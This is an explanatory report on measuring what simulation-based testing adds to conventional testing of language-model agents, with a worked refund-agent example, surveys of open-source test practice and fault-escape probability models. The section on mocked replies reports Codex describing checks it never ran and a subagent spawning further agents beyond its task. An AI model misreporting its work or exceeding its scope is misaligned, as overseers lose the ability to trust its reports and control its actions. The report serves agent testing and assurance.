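# Measuring the assurance that simulation-based testing of autonomous agents adds to conventional testing

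## What each kind of test can show about an autonomous agent

Simulation-based testing runs a whole autonomous agent in an artificial environment that responds to its actions over many steps. Makers of driverless cars use virtual streets, robot builders use models of physics, and developers of language-model agents use simulated customers and copies of company databases. All of them also rely on older ways of checking software and business processes. Anyone deciding whether an agent may act with less supervision therefore needs to know how much the simulated runs add to what the older tests have shown.

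*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. It distinguishes the level of autonomy (how far people can reduce their involvement) from its scope (how much the system does by itself). A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which chooses what to do next, and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and limits.

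Tests of an autonomous agent should supply assurance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim must be a true-or-false statement about a defined property under stated conditions, such as "the agent wrongly pays fewer than one in a hundred small refund requests" rather than "the agent is safe". Evidence for the claim can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits, and other people must be able to check it. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, points out that assurance is not a guarantee. An organisation needs more assurance when failure is more likely or would do more damage, and when more systems are in use or they run for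 longer.

### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer has a language-model agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and proposes a payment or a refusal. A person must approve every payment. This review costs $1.50 a request, or $15,000 a month, and catches 80% of the wrong payments. Each wrong payment that gets through costs the retailer $120. The retailer now proposes to let the agent pay small refunds without this review.

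Whether that saves money depends on what share of requests the agent would wrongly pay, which nobody knows yet. If it would wrongly pay 1% of all requests, the reviewer stops 80 bad payments a month, preventing $9,600 of losses at a cost of $15,000. If it would wrongly pay 2%, the reviewer prevents $19,200 of losses, which is more than the cost. For small refunds alone, the cost and the prevented losses shrink in proportion. The tests therefore have to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate, which is much harder than telling a working agent from a broken one.

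Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer a four-level scale for describing such a change.

| Level | What the agent does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0, suggest | Recommends actions; a person approves each one beforehand | The present arrangement |
| L1, plan | Breaks a task into steps; a person approves the plan | Staff approve "check the return, refund, close the ticket" |
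| L2, execute | Acts within set boundaries and passes a case on when its confidence falls below a threshold | Pays small refunds and hands doubtful ones to staff |
| L3, delegate | Acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards | Pays all small refunds; staff read the report |

The proposal would move small refunds from L0 to L2, or to L3 if the agent never hands a doubtful case back. Large refunds would stay at L0. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, the retailer would raise the level of autonomy over a narrow scope. The boundaries form the agent's operating envelope, which is the stated actions, limits and conditions within which it may act.

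Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of the scale. They present this as a design requirement and leave engineers to set the numbers. A retailer can therefore tell from the scale that L2 needs more evidence than the level below it, but not how much.

### Unit tests and integration tests

A unit test checks one component in isolation, with fixed inputs and an expected output. The refund limit suits unit testing well because it is a few lines of code in the harness. A developer runs that code with amounts one cent under the limit, exactly at the limit and one cent over, and checks that it rejects only the last. The test runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time.

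A pass shows that the rule is right for those amounts. It doesn't show whether the agent will submit the right amount or whether the customer has returned the goods. It also doesn't show whether an insistent customer can get the agent to split one large refund into two that are each under the limit, in which case the retailer would lose the money even though the limit worked correctly.

An integration test checks that several components work together, often with stand-ins (mocks) for some of them. For the refund agent, a developer might replace the language model with a script that always orders a $40 refund. The developer then checks that the payment system receives one request to pay $40 to the right account, and that a lost connection does not trigger a second payment.

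*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use this method. In one test of an agent that assists drivers, a script supplies the model's first replies to steer the conversation, and then the real model takes over. The test passes if the agent books an appointment for winter tyres with the right tool and the right details. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues also warn that a test with stand-ins for every component reveals little about how the components work together. With a scripted model, the refund test shows that a correct decision leads to a correct payment, but not whether the real model makes the correct decision.

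Test coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, does not close this gap. The tests for the drivers' agent reached 96% coverage, missing only one of 136 statements. But no statement in the code determines whether a particular customer deserves a refund. The model decides that in each conversation, so a tester can execute every line of the harness without learning what the model will decide.

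### The control walkthrough

The third conventional method, the walkthrough, comes from financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its current standard, *AS 2201*, covers audits of internal control, meaning the safeguards that keep a company's financial reports accurate. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's processes until it reaches the financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. The auditor also questions people, watches them work, inspects documents and repeats some of the checks. Walkthroughs predate *AS 2201*, since the SEC notice for the standard's predecessor lists a section on performing them.

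A reviewer could likewise follow one refund from the customer's first message to the entry in the ledger, checking where the agent confirms the customer's identity, who can change the refund limit, and where doubtful cases go and who reads them. The reviewer may discover that the system does not total each customer's refunds, so nothing would stop a split refund. A unit test could not have found this gap because there is no component to test.

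The auditing standard distinguishes deficiencies in a control's design from deficiencies in its operation. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when it would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when staff or software fail to carry out a sound design as intended, or when the person responsible lacks the authority or skill to do the job well. The retailer's human review is well designed, because someone with authority sees every payment before it goes out, but it is deficient in operation, because the reviewer misses one wrong payment in five.

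According to the PCAOB, walkthroughs are ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. They may also be enough to judge its operation, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did during the walkthrough. An auditor who happened to follow one wrong payment would have an 80% chance of seeing the reviewer catch it, and could conclude that the control always works. More extensive testing gives more evidence. Under the standard, a control can be effective despite occasional deviations.

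Fully automated controls need less testing because they are generally not subject to human failure. If the program has not changed since the last test, and the company's general safeguards over its computer systems remain effective, the auditor may rely on the earlier result. This reasoning applies to the refund limit but not to the agent's own judgement, because the agent may refuse a claim on Monday and pay an identical one on Tuesday even if its software has not changed.

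### A simulated dispute

In a simulation, a second language model can play the customer. For example, the customer might ask for a refund ten days after the deadline, insist that a shop assistant promised an extension, get angry, and finally suggest two half-refunds. The agent works with a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no money.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes one such customer-service simulation in software-testing terms. Each test case consists of a customer's goal and a reference sequence of actions that would satisfy it. The model playing the customer generates the test input during the conversation. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the reference actions would have produced and checks the agent's replies for required text.

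Checking the database matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. It also outlines a refund test in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and close the ticket within ten turns.

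A run of the simulated dispute shows whether the model, harness and tools together reach the right result in that situation, and repeated runs show how often they do. None of the conventional tests described above could reveal an agent that holds firm for six messages and gives in at the seventh. *2.1 System-level verification*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, relies mainly on testing in the real world or in simulation for evidence about a system as a whole. Testing the refund agent in the real world would cost $120 for each mistake it made.

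Running the simulated dispute does not show how closely it resembles real ones. A simulation's representativeness is how fully its situations cover those the agent will meet in use, and its fidelity is how closely the agent's result in a simulated situation matches its result in the same real one. Anthropic lists false confidence among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match real use.

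The final check can also be wrong. The model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one simulated flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic treats this as a fault in the test, but an airline might reasonably treat it as a fault in the agent, as might a retailer whose agent finds loopholes in the refund policy.

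### Why fixed expected outputs fit agents badly

Conventional tests require someone to write down the right answer in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that this is often impossible for agents, because the same request may have many acceptable responses. For example, two differently worded refusals can both be right.

The number of steps adds to the difficulty. A misreading in the first step can carry through later steps and become visible only at the end. Agents that repair software often take more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps independently had a 99% chance of going right, the whole sequence would go right only 67% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an agent may notice an error and recover, or build on it and make things worse.

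Anthropic found that tests that prescribe an agent's steps are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. Kohl and colleagues nevertheless check the order of steps for an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. Different services produce similar error messages, so an agent that reads the messages before learning how the system fits together is likely to go wrong. Testers can reconcile the two positions by fixing the order of steps only where that order is itself a requirement. The refund agent must confirm a customer's identity before it pays, but it hardly matters whether it reads the policy or the customer's order first.

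An agent's results can also vary between runs. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, if the runs are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites figures for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on simulated retail tasks. The model succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have passed some tasks nearly always and failed others most of the time. A tester therefore needs to run one dispute eight times and also run eight disputes once each, because the two tests provide different information.

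Newer models still vary. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gives them three attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra was steady on tasks in the "stop" category, while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier there than in the "go" category. Eleven of 13 agents got no "divert" task right on all three attempts. Those failures recurred across attempts, so they were fairly predictable.

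Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. An agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails, such as a refund agent that wrongly pays the same claim every time, also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Across 15 models, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

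One response, proposed in *AgentAssay* (2026), is to replace the single pass or fail result with a three-valued verdict based on statistics. For the retailer, the expected output would then be a rate, such as a correct decision in at least 99% of runs, rather than a particular reply.

### Three meanings of added assurance

People who report that simulation "added assurance" can mean different things. Often they mean that it found more faults. This fits an old principle of software testing, which Kohl and colleagues repeat, that a successful test finds an unknown error and that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. If the simulated customer obtains a split refund and no earlier test had exposed that weakness, simulation has found one more fault.

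They can also mean a tighter failure-rate bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. The retailer needs this bound to choose between the 1% case and the 2% case. A long series of simulated disputes without a wrong payment finds no faults, but it lowers the bound for disputes of that kind.

They can also mean a better supported claim of safety. For traditional systems, as Dstl explains, engineers break a broad requirement into precise smaller ones, test those, and use the results to support a conclusion about the whole. With AI the breakdown is much looser, and the separate pieces of evidence are harder to combine. Simulated disputes can help, because each one tests the refund limit, the payment system and the model's judgement together. How much they support a claim about real customers depends on how closely the simulated customers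 resemble real ones.

Testing can reveal a fault without establishing how often the corrected agent will fail. Suppose a simulation exposes the split refund and a developer rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent it. The earlier runs tested the agent with its old instructions, so the retailer cannot simply apply the old failure-rate bound to the revised agent.

Whichever meaning applies, the aim is to measure what simulation adds once the other tests have been done. Tuan and Sanyal report a case from a Vietnamese bank where an agent screened new customers in shadow mode, which means it processed real cases but nobody carried out its decisions. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list before a simulation exposed the cause, a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation was clearly useful, but a unit test of that rule with one accented name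 would probably have found the same fault with far less effort. The discovery therefore counts as something simulation added only if the bank had already done its unit testing properly.

Anthropic compares the various methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where a failure that gets through a hole in one slice is stopped by the next. This works only to the extent that the methods miss different failures. If simulation finds 20 faults and conventional tests had already found 17 of them, simulation has contributed three. That count also depends on how testers classify their tests, because an integration test with a real model and a scripted customer, like the one for winter tyres, already does part of what a simulation does. If a team has done little conventional testing, simulation will find many new faults, many of which a few unit tests could have found.

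## How well agents are tested without simulation

Developers of open-source agents publish their tests, so anyone can check how much conventional testing they do. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 popular language-model agents on GitHub. They found conventional tests in 87% of the projects and tests of security or safety in about 60%. Half had a way to evaluate the agent's choices, such as benchmark tasks or hostile scenarios. Only eight projects (5%) tested for similar attacks or for prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as a customer's message, contains instructions that divert it from its task.

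These figures show only that tests exist, since a project with three tests counts the same as one with three thousand. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the popular projects by searching GitHub for applications built on agent frameworks, which are software kits that supply a ready-made harness. Of 1,144 applications under active development, only 439 (38%) had more than one test file. The two surveys used different criteria, and Hasan and colleagues recognised test files by their names, so they may have missed some. Still, the difference in results suggests that many less popular agents have hardly any tests. Neither survey covers agents that companies build privately for their own use, like the retailer's.

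### What developers test

Hasan and colleagues also read 377 tests from 39 frameworks and 382 from the applications, and recorded which component each one checked. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which mostly behave the same way every time, and less than 5% went to the part of the agent in which the model plans and decides. About 1% of the tests concerned prompts, the written instructions given to the model. That is only about four tests in samples of this size, so the exact share is uncertain, though clearly small.

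The refund agent's prompt contains the retailer's refund policy. If its developers followed the same pattern, they would have many tests for looking up orders and sending payments, but they might have none that would fail if rewording the prompt made the agent accept late returns. An update to the underlying model could have the same effect even if the prompt stayed the same.

Hasan and colleagues call this allocation of effort rational but incomplete. DeepEval, one method for testing variable replies, uses a second language model to grade the agent's answer against written criteria. It appeared in about 1% of the application tests and no framework tests. Developers more often loosen an ordinary test, for example by checking that a reply contains a certain item instead of comparing the whole reply with a fixed text.

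### Harness code that depends on the model

Most of the effort goes into the harness, and *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined how well developers had tested it in ten large open-source systems. Each had at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a test suite that the researchers could run. The systems ranged from about 13,000 lines of code to 851,000.

The researchers concentrated on the part of the harness that depends on the model's output. A statement belongs to this part if it uses a value from the model, or if the model's output determines whether it runs. The dependence may be indirect. To find these statements, the researchers wrote a program that starts at every call to a model and follows the output through assignments, function calls and decisions. It marks each statement that the output affects and stops when it finds no more.

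Suppose the refund agent's model outputs a refund of $40. The lines of code that read this amount and compare it with the refund limit depend on the model. So does the line that sends the payment, because it runs only if the amount is within the limit. The code that connects to the order database at startup doesn't depend on the model.

Model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines in the average project but 32% of the branches, the paths a program can take at each decision. Xiong and colleagues measured the existing tests' coverage of this code and their mutation score, the share of small changes deliberately made to the code that the tests detect. A test detects a change if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one.

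| System | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Web browsing | 28% | 25% | 25% |
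| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data science | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Mean | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

In eight of the ten projects, the tests covered a smaller share of the model-dependent lines than of the code as a whole. In the other two, Roo Code and Kimi Code, they covered a larger share. Because scores were as far apart as 71% and 4%, the mean is a poor guide to any particular agent, and the retailer would have to measure its own agent.

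About 38% of the planted changes were in code that no test executed. Another 26% were in code that the tests did execute, but no test failed. Where the tests ran the altered code, they detected only about 56% of the changes. A high coverage figure can therefore mislead. Kimi Code's tests executed 93% of the lines but missed 29% of the changes. A mutation score is also only a rough guide to how many real faults the tests would find, because planted changes are simpler than many real faults and some do not alter what the program does.

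Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 of the conditions on which this code makes its decisions. Tests had tried every outcome for only 26% of them and had missed half of them entirely. Tests had tried every outcome for 50% of the conditions that enforce a policy, the highest share, although the sample contained only 30 of these. The share was 18% for recovery from errors and 14% for orchestration, the code that controls how the agent's work proceeds. The researchers suggest that policy checks are easy to test because a developer can see what inputs they need, whereas the other conditions depend on what happened earlier in a run.

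The retailer's refund limit is probably among the best-tested parts of the harness, while the code for when the payment system stops responding halfway through a refund is probably among the worst-tested. A mistake in that code could make the retailer pay a customer twice.

### Better tests at a low price

All ten projects use mocks heavily for the model and other components. Xiong and colleagues note that this agrees with *Tangent*, another 2026 study of how developers test agents. But the projects' results differ widely, so using mocks does not by itself make tests thorough.

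The researchers compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw to find out why. Kimi Code's developers had built a reusable kit of fake models, scripted replies and local servers. The scripted replies contain all the fields that the rest of the harness expects, so developers can easily write new tests that get past the first few checks and reach deeper code. OpenClaw's tests also contain many mocks, but its developers assembled them case by case. The comparison covers only two projects, and Kimi Code's developers may have put more effort into testing generally.

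Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write such tests automatically. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests do not reach and prompts the model to write a test for it. The prompt explains how to keep mock replies realistic, and the model can look up the definitions of the objects it needs to imitate. HarnessTester runs the test, then repeats the process with the code that is still untested. In two hours per project, it raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the best rival tool in each project.

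To see whether the new tests would find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 that developers of the ten systems had already fixed. They gave each tool the old code and the bug's location, but not its description or the fix. They counted a bug as found if the tool's test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, and a person then confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug.

HarnessTester found 43 of the 250 bugs, while the best general-purpose tools found two. A version of HarnessTester without the guidance and the look-up function found 15, and much of the advantage therefore came from making the mocks realistic. HarnessTester also raised seven false alarms, some from mocks that broke the harness's rules. In one, the test left out a required field and counted the program's failure to handle this as a bug.

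The comparison with the rivals needs care because they were general tools for ordinary software. The task was also hard for every tool, since the researchers kept only bugs that no existing test could expose. HarnessTester itself missed 83% of the bugs, even with information about where to look. But all the tools used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and a stronger model might well find more.

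The researchers also ran HarnessTester on recent releases, limiting it to 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared. The language model cost about $82, or less than a dollar per new bug, not counting the time people spent inspecting failed tests and reporting bugs.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from it first. The code that removed them did not look at lists inside other lists, so a secret stored there stayed in the saved file. The test that found the bug put a made-up secret in such a list, saved the history and searched the file for it.

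### What mocked replies give up

Kohl and colleagues value mocked models because they reply instantly, cost nothing to run and give the same answer every time. They also use them to reproduce complaints. Their agents keep traces, which are detailed records of each model call and tool call. When a customer reports a mistake, a developer takes the customer's messages from the trace, scripts the earlier part of the conversation if necessary, and writes a test that fails in the same way, then changes the agent until the test passes. The team found that this made faults easier to diagnose, but acknowledges that it has not compared development with and without such tests.

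The obvious loss is the model's own judgement, as in the scripted $40 refund. In *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Donheiser (2026) imagines an agent that passes all its unit tests but searches the web every time a user says hello.

Tests with scripted model replies can also miss faults in the harness, because some appear only after a reply that developers did not think to script. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such faults in the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. Of 3,037 bug reports that had attracted discussion, 255 (8.4%) described a fault that depended on a particular reply from the model.

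In one case, Codex started a second agent to do part of a job and gave it a copy of the conversation so far. The second agent was supposed to do its part, but it treated the earlier instructions as its own and started more agents. A test with a scripted second agent that always did its task would not have revealed the problem.

The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 reports, was a silent error, where the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. One user found that Codex had described a series of checks it never carried out. It had no permission to use the necessary tools, and the log contained no record of their use. The retailer's agent might similarly write "I have confirmed that your parcel arrived" without looking it up. A developer can test for this by putting that sentence into a mock and checking that the harness blocks payment without a matching log entry, but may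 never think to write the test without having seen the failure.

The other 92% of the reports did not depend on a particular reply, so developers might have found those faults even with a scripted model. This supports the case for better conventional tests. However, 8.4% is probably too low an estimate of what mocks miss, because users can report a silent error only if they notice it. The count also covers faults in how the harness handles a reply, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent makes a bad decision that the harness carries out correctly.

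Developers can avoid some of the loss by mocking the tools and keeping the real model. Kohl and colleagues do this with their agent for diagnosing faults in cloud services. They script the logs and measurements that the tools return, then check whether the model identifies the cause they had in mind. The retailer could give the real model a scripted order and delivery record, along with one message from a customer, and see whether it proposes a payment. This would test the model's judgement, but not how it responds to a customer who argues back, and developers would have to run the test many times.

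### The missing figures for walkthroughs

None of these surveys measures control walkthroughs, because the researchers searched public code and auditors record walkthroughs in working papers. However, Dai and colleagues did a review similar to the part of a walkthrough that examines design. They traced how each agent could get from a model's decision to a sensitive action, such as running a command or reading a password, and recorded the controls along the way.

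Of the 157 projects, 152 had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not protect another. Most of these projects (93%) had some form of approval or authorisation, but about 30% had no sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an action can do. In one project, someone could apparently run commands on the host computer without logging in. The retailer could also have an unprotected route if staff approve refunds that come from the chat window but a nightly program sends others straight to the payment system. A unit test of the approval step would pass, and a simulated customer using the chat window would never trigger the nightly program.

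Dai and colleagues present these findings as places that need checking, not as confirmed weaknesses. They had no list of known gaps to compare their findings with, so they report no detection rate.

The retailer could estimate how often its own reviewers notice missing controls. It would remove, say, ten controls from a description of the refund process and ask a reviewer who does not know which ones are missing to walk through it. If the reviewer noticed eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would still run from about 44% to 97%, so ten controls would give only a rough estimate. The result would also apply only to gaps like the ones the retailer had planted.

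### Choosing a fair baseline

Because conventional testing varies so much, two teams can run the same simulation and reach very different conclusions about its value. Suppose the refund agent has 100 faults, and a $20,000 simulation finds half of the faults that conventional tests miss. If the conventional tests find 34, in line with the mean mutation score in the harness study, the simulation finds 33 of the remaining 66, at about $600 each.

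Suppose the retailer first spends $5,000 on better conventional tests, which raises their total from 34 to 70, close to Kimi Code's score. The 36 extra faults cost about $140 each. The simulation then finds only 15 more, at about $1,330 each. It is as good as before, but it adds less than half as much. The costs are invented, and a mutation score is not a count of real faults, but the calculation shows how a weak baseline exaggerates the value of simulation. Both kinds of testing draw on the same budget, so a retailer with hardly any conventional tests should probably buy those first.

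However, better conventional tests reduce what simulation adds only if they find faults that simulation would also have found, and the harness study did not include a simulation. Simulation might have missed the leak in Browser Use, for example, because a simulated task could have ended successfully with the secret still in the saved history, and nobody would have noticed unless the final check looked there. Conversely, better tests with a scripted model would not expose an agent that gives in to an insistent customer.

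It would also be unfair to compare simulation with every conventional test that someone could have written. With hindsight, a short unit test could have caught the dropped accents at the Vietnamese bank. But HarnessTester missed most of the 250 bugs even when it had their locations, which suggests that the same isn't true of every fault that a simulation exposes. A fairer method is to set the budget for conventional tests in advance, let the developers spend it before they see any simulation results, and count only the faults they find. If they publish the mutation score of those tests along with the number of additional faults that simulation found, readers can tell whether simulation was compared with tests like Kimi Code's or tests like RD-Agent's.

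## Probability models of what a second kind of test adds

The cost calculation for the refund agent assumed that a simulation finds half of the faults that conventional tests have missed, whatever those faults are. In practice, that share depends on how much the faults the simulation misses differ from those the conventional tests miss. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) expressed this relationship as a formula in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

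### How often two methods miss the same fault

In this model, each possible fault has a difficulty for each testing method, defined as the probability that one application of the method, such as 500 simulated conversations, misses the fault. Let *a* be this probability for conventional tests and *b* for simulation. Both vary from fault to fault.

The model assumes that, for any one fault, the two methods succeed or fail independently. The chance that both miss it is then *a* × *b*. The escape rate, which is the share of faults that pass every test, is the average of *a* × *b* over all faults, with common faults counting for more. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

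escape rate = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method to find also tend to be hard for the other. More faults then escape both methods than if you simply multiplied the two average miss rates. If each method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and fewer faults escape.

Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer even though the methods work independently on each fault. A fault that has already escaped the conventional tests is probably hard to find, so it may well escape the simulation too.

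The same reasoning shows why repeating a method brings diminishing returns. If *a* and *b* are the same, their covariance is the variance of *a*, which is never negative. A second round of the same kind of testing therefore does worse than simple multiplication suggests, unless every fault is equally hard to find.

### Two simulators with the same average

Suppose half of the refund agent's faults are in its code and half are in its behaviour, meaning the decisions the model makes. The retailer can choose between two simulators. Simulator A has persistent, argumentative customers but only a crude copy of the payment system. Simulator B has an excellent copy of the payment system but polite customers who rarely argue. The percentages in this table are invented.

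| | Faults in code | Faults in behaviour | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests miss | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Simulator A misses | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Simulator B misses | 15% | 75% | 45% |
| Conventional tests and A both miss | 12% | 27% | 19.5% |
| Conventional tests and B both miss | 3% | 67.5% | 35.25% |

Simulators A and B each miss 45% of all faults, so they are equally good when used alone. Multiplying the average miss rates (55% for conventional testing and 45% for either simulator) would give an escape rate of 24.75%. But the covariance is −5.25 percentage points for A and +10.5 for B, so adding A cuts the escape rate from 55% to 19.5%, while adding B cuts it only to 35.25%.

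Simulator B is better than the conventional tests at finding both kinds of fault, but it adds much less than A does because it is weak at finding the same kind of fault as they are. A developer who compared the simulators only by their overall detection rates would see no difference between them. If the retailer knew only the two averages, 55% and 45%, the combined escape rate could be anywhere from zero to 45%.

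Sorting faults into two broad classes is a simplification, because faults within a class also differ in difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues checked how much this matters with data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which some students looked for planted faults by reading code and others by running tests. They calculated that 18.9% of the faults would escape both methods when they used each fault's own miss rate, and 18.8% when they used only two classes. The close match surprised them, and other classes might work less well. Because each student used only one method, the experiment did not test the assumption that the methods work independently on any given fault.

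### Two ways to define the addition

The simplest way to define what simulation adds is to compare the escape rate with and without it. Added to the conventional tests, simulator A lowers the escape rate by 35.5 percentage points and simulator B lowers it by 19.75. This is the right comparison if the conventional tests are finished and the only choice is whether to also run a simulation.

If the retailer could spend the same money on more conventional tests, it should compare the simulation with those. Suppose a simulation costs as much as the conventional tests did, and a second team could write a new set of unit and integration tests for the same price. If the new set has the same miss rates as the old one, the two sets together miss 4% of code faults and 81% of behaviour faults, or 42.5% overall. By this definition, simulator A adds 23 percentage points (42.5 − 19.5) and simulator B adds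 only 7.25.

The result also depends on price. If simulator B cost three times as much as the conventional tests, the retailer could buy three more sets of conventional tests instead. The escape rate would then be 32.9%, lower than with B. Simulator A would remain the better purchase until it cost about eight times as much as the conventional tests, because even many more conventional tests would find few behaviour faults.

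These figures probably overstate the benefit of the extra conventional tests. The calculation assumes that all faults in a class are equally hard to find, which understates how often a repeated method misses the same ones. In the railway data, the two-class calculation gave an escape rate of 20.7% after two rounds of code reading, but the calculation with individual faults gave 24.4%.

Littlewood and colleagues proved a general result: if two rounds of one method would be exactly as effective as two rounds of another, one round of each is better than two rounds of either, provided the methods differ in which faults are hard for them to find. Conventional tests and simulator B do not meet the condition of equal effectiveness, because B is the stronger method for both classes. Two rounds with B would leave only 29.25% of faults, fewer than one round of each. A retailer that had not yet done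 any testing might therefore do better to run B twice than to combine it with conventional tests, although combining A with either would be better still.

*A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) extends this approach by measuring each technique's contribution in money. The contribution is the future cost that the developer avoids by finding faults that earlier techniques missed, so faults that would have cost more count for more.

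### Why finding many faults may not help much

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) judges a testing method by how often the software fails in use after developers have fixed everything the tests exposed. It compares operational testing, which draws cases at random in the same proportions as real use, with debug testing, which concentrates on cases where the tester expects faults. A simulator does operational testing if its customers match the retailer's real customers, and debug testing if it is full of fraudsters and unusual returns.

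Let *q* be the share of real cases in which a particular fault makes the software fail, and *d* the chance that one test exposes it. After *T* tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − *d*)^*T*, so it contributes an expected *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* to the failure rate. Summing over all faults gives the expected failure rate of the finished software. In operational testing, *d* equals *q*, so the faults that cause the most failures are also the easiest to find. Debug testing has no such link, and it can be much better or much worse than operational testing.

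One of the paper's examples is a program with six faults. One fault causes a failure in 1% of cases and the other five in 0.1% each, for a total of 1.5%. A debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each fault. Each small fault has a 50% chance of being found by its test, but the large one has only a 1% chance. This tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time, compared with 9% for someone who runs six operational tests. But the expected failure rate falls only to 1.24%, not far below the 1.44% that operational testing achieves. The debug tester is also slightly less likely to get the failure rate down to 1% (4% against 6%).

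With these six faults, the refund agent would make 150 wrong payments in 10,000 requests. Fixing four of the small faults would reduce this to 110, while fixing only the large one would reduce it to 50. Frankl and colleagues call an extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding faults but the software hardly gets more reliable.

The formula for escape rates also works for failure rates if each fault is weighted by the share of failures it causes. This weighting can change which simulator is better. Suppose code faults make up half of the refund agent's faults but cause 90% of its wrong payments. After conventional tests, adding simulator A would leave 13.5% of the original failures, while adding simulator B would leave 9.5%. With these miss rates, B is better when code faults cause more than about 82% of the wrong payments. The retailer therefore needs to know which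 faults its customers would run into most often, as well as which ones each simulator can find.

The best strategy may also depend on how many tests the retailer can run. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, debug testing is good at finding one large fault but very poor at finding 19 small ones. After 400 tests, it leaves a slightly lower expected failure rate than operational testing (0.23% against 0.25%). The expected rates are equal at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 tests operational testing leaves the much lower rate (0.07% against 0.19%). Operational testing also provides a direct estimate of the remaining failure rate, although a precise estimate takes many runs.

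The analysis assumes that testers notice every failure and that every fix works without introducing new faults. This is optimistic for a language-model agent, because rewriting a prompt to fix one kind of mistake may cause another.

### How a passed simulation changes confidence

A simulation can be useful even if it finds no faults, because a pass is evidence that the agent is sound. Here, an agent is sound if it wrongly pays fewer than 1% of small refund requests. After the conventional tests, the retailer is 60% confident that its agent is sound. It believes that a sound agent would pass the simulation 95% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time.

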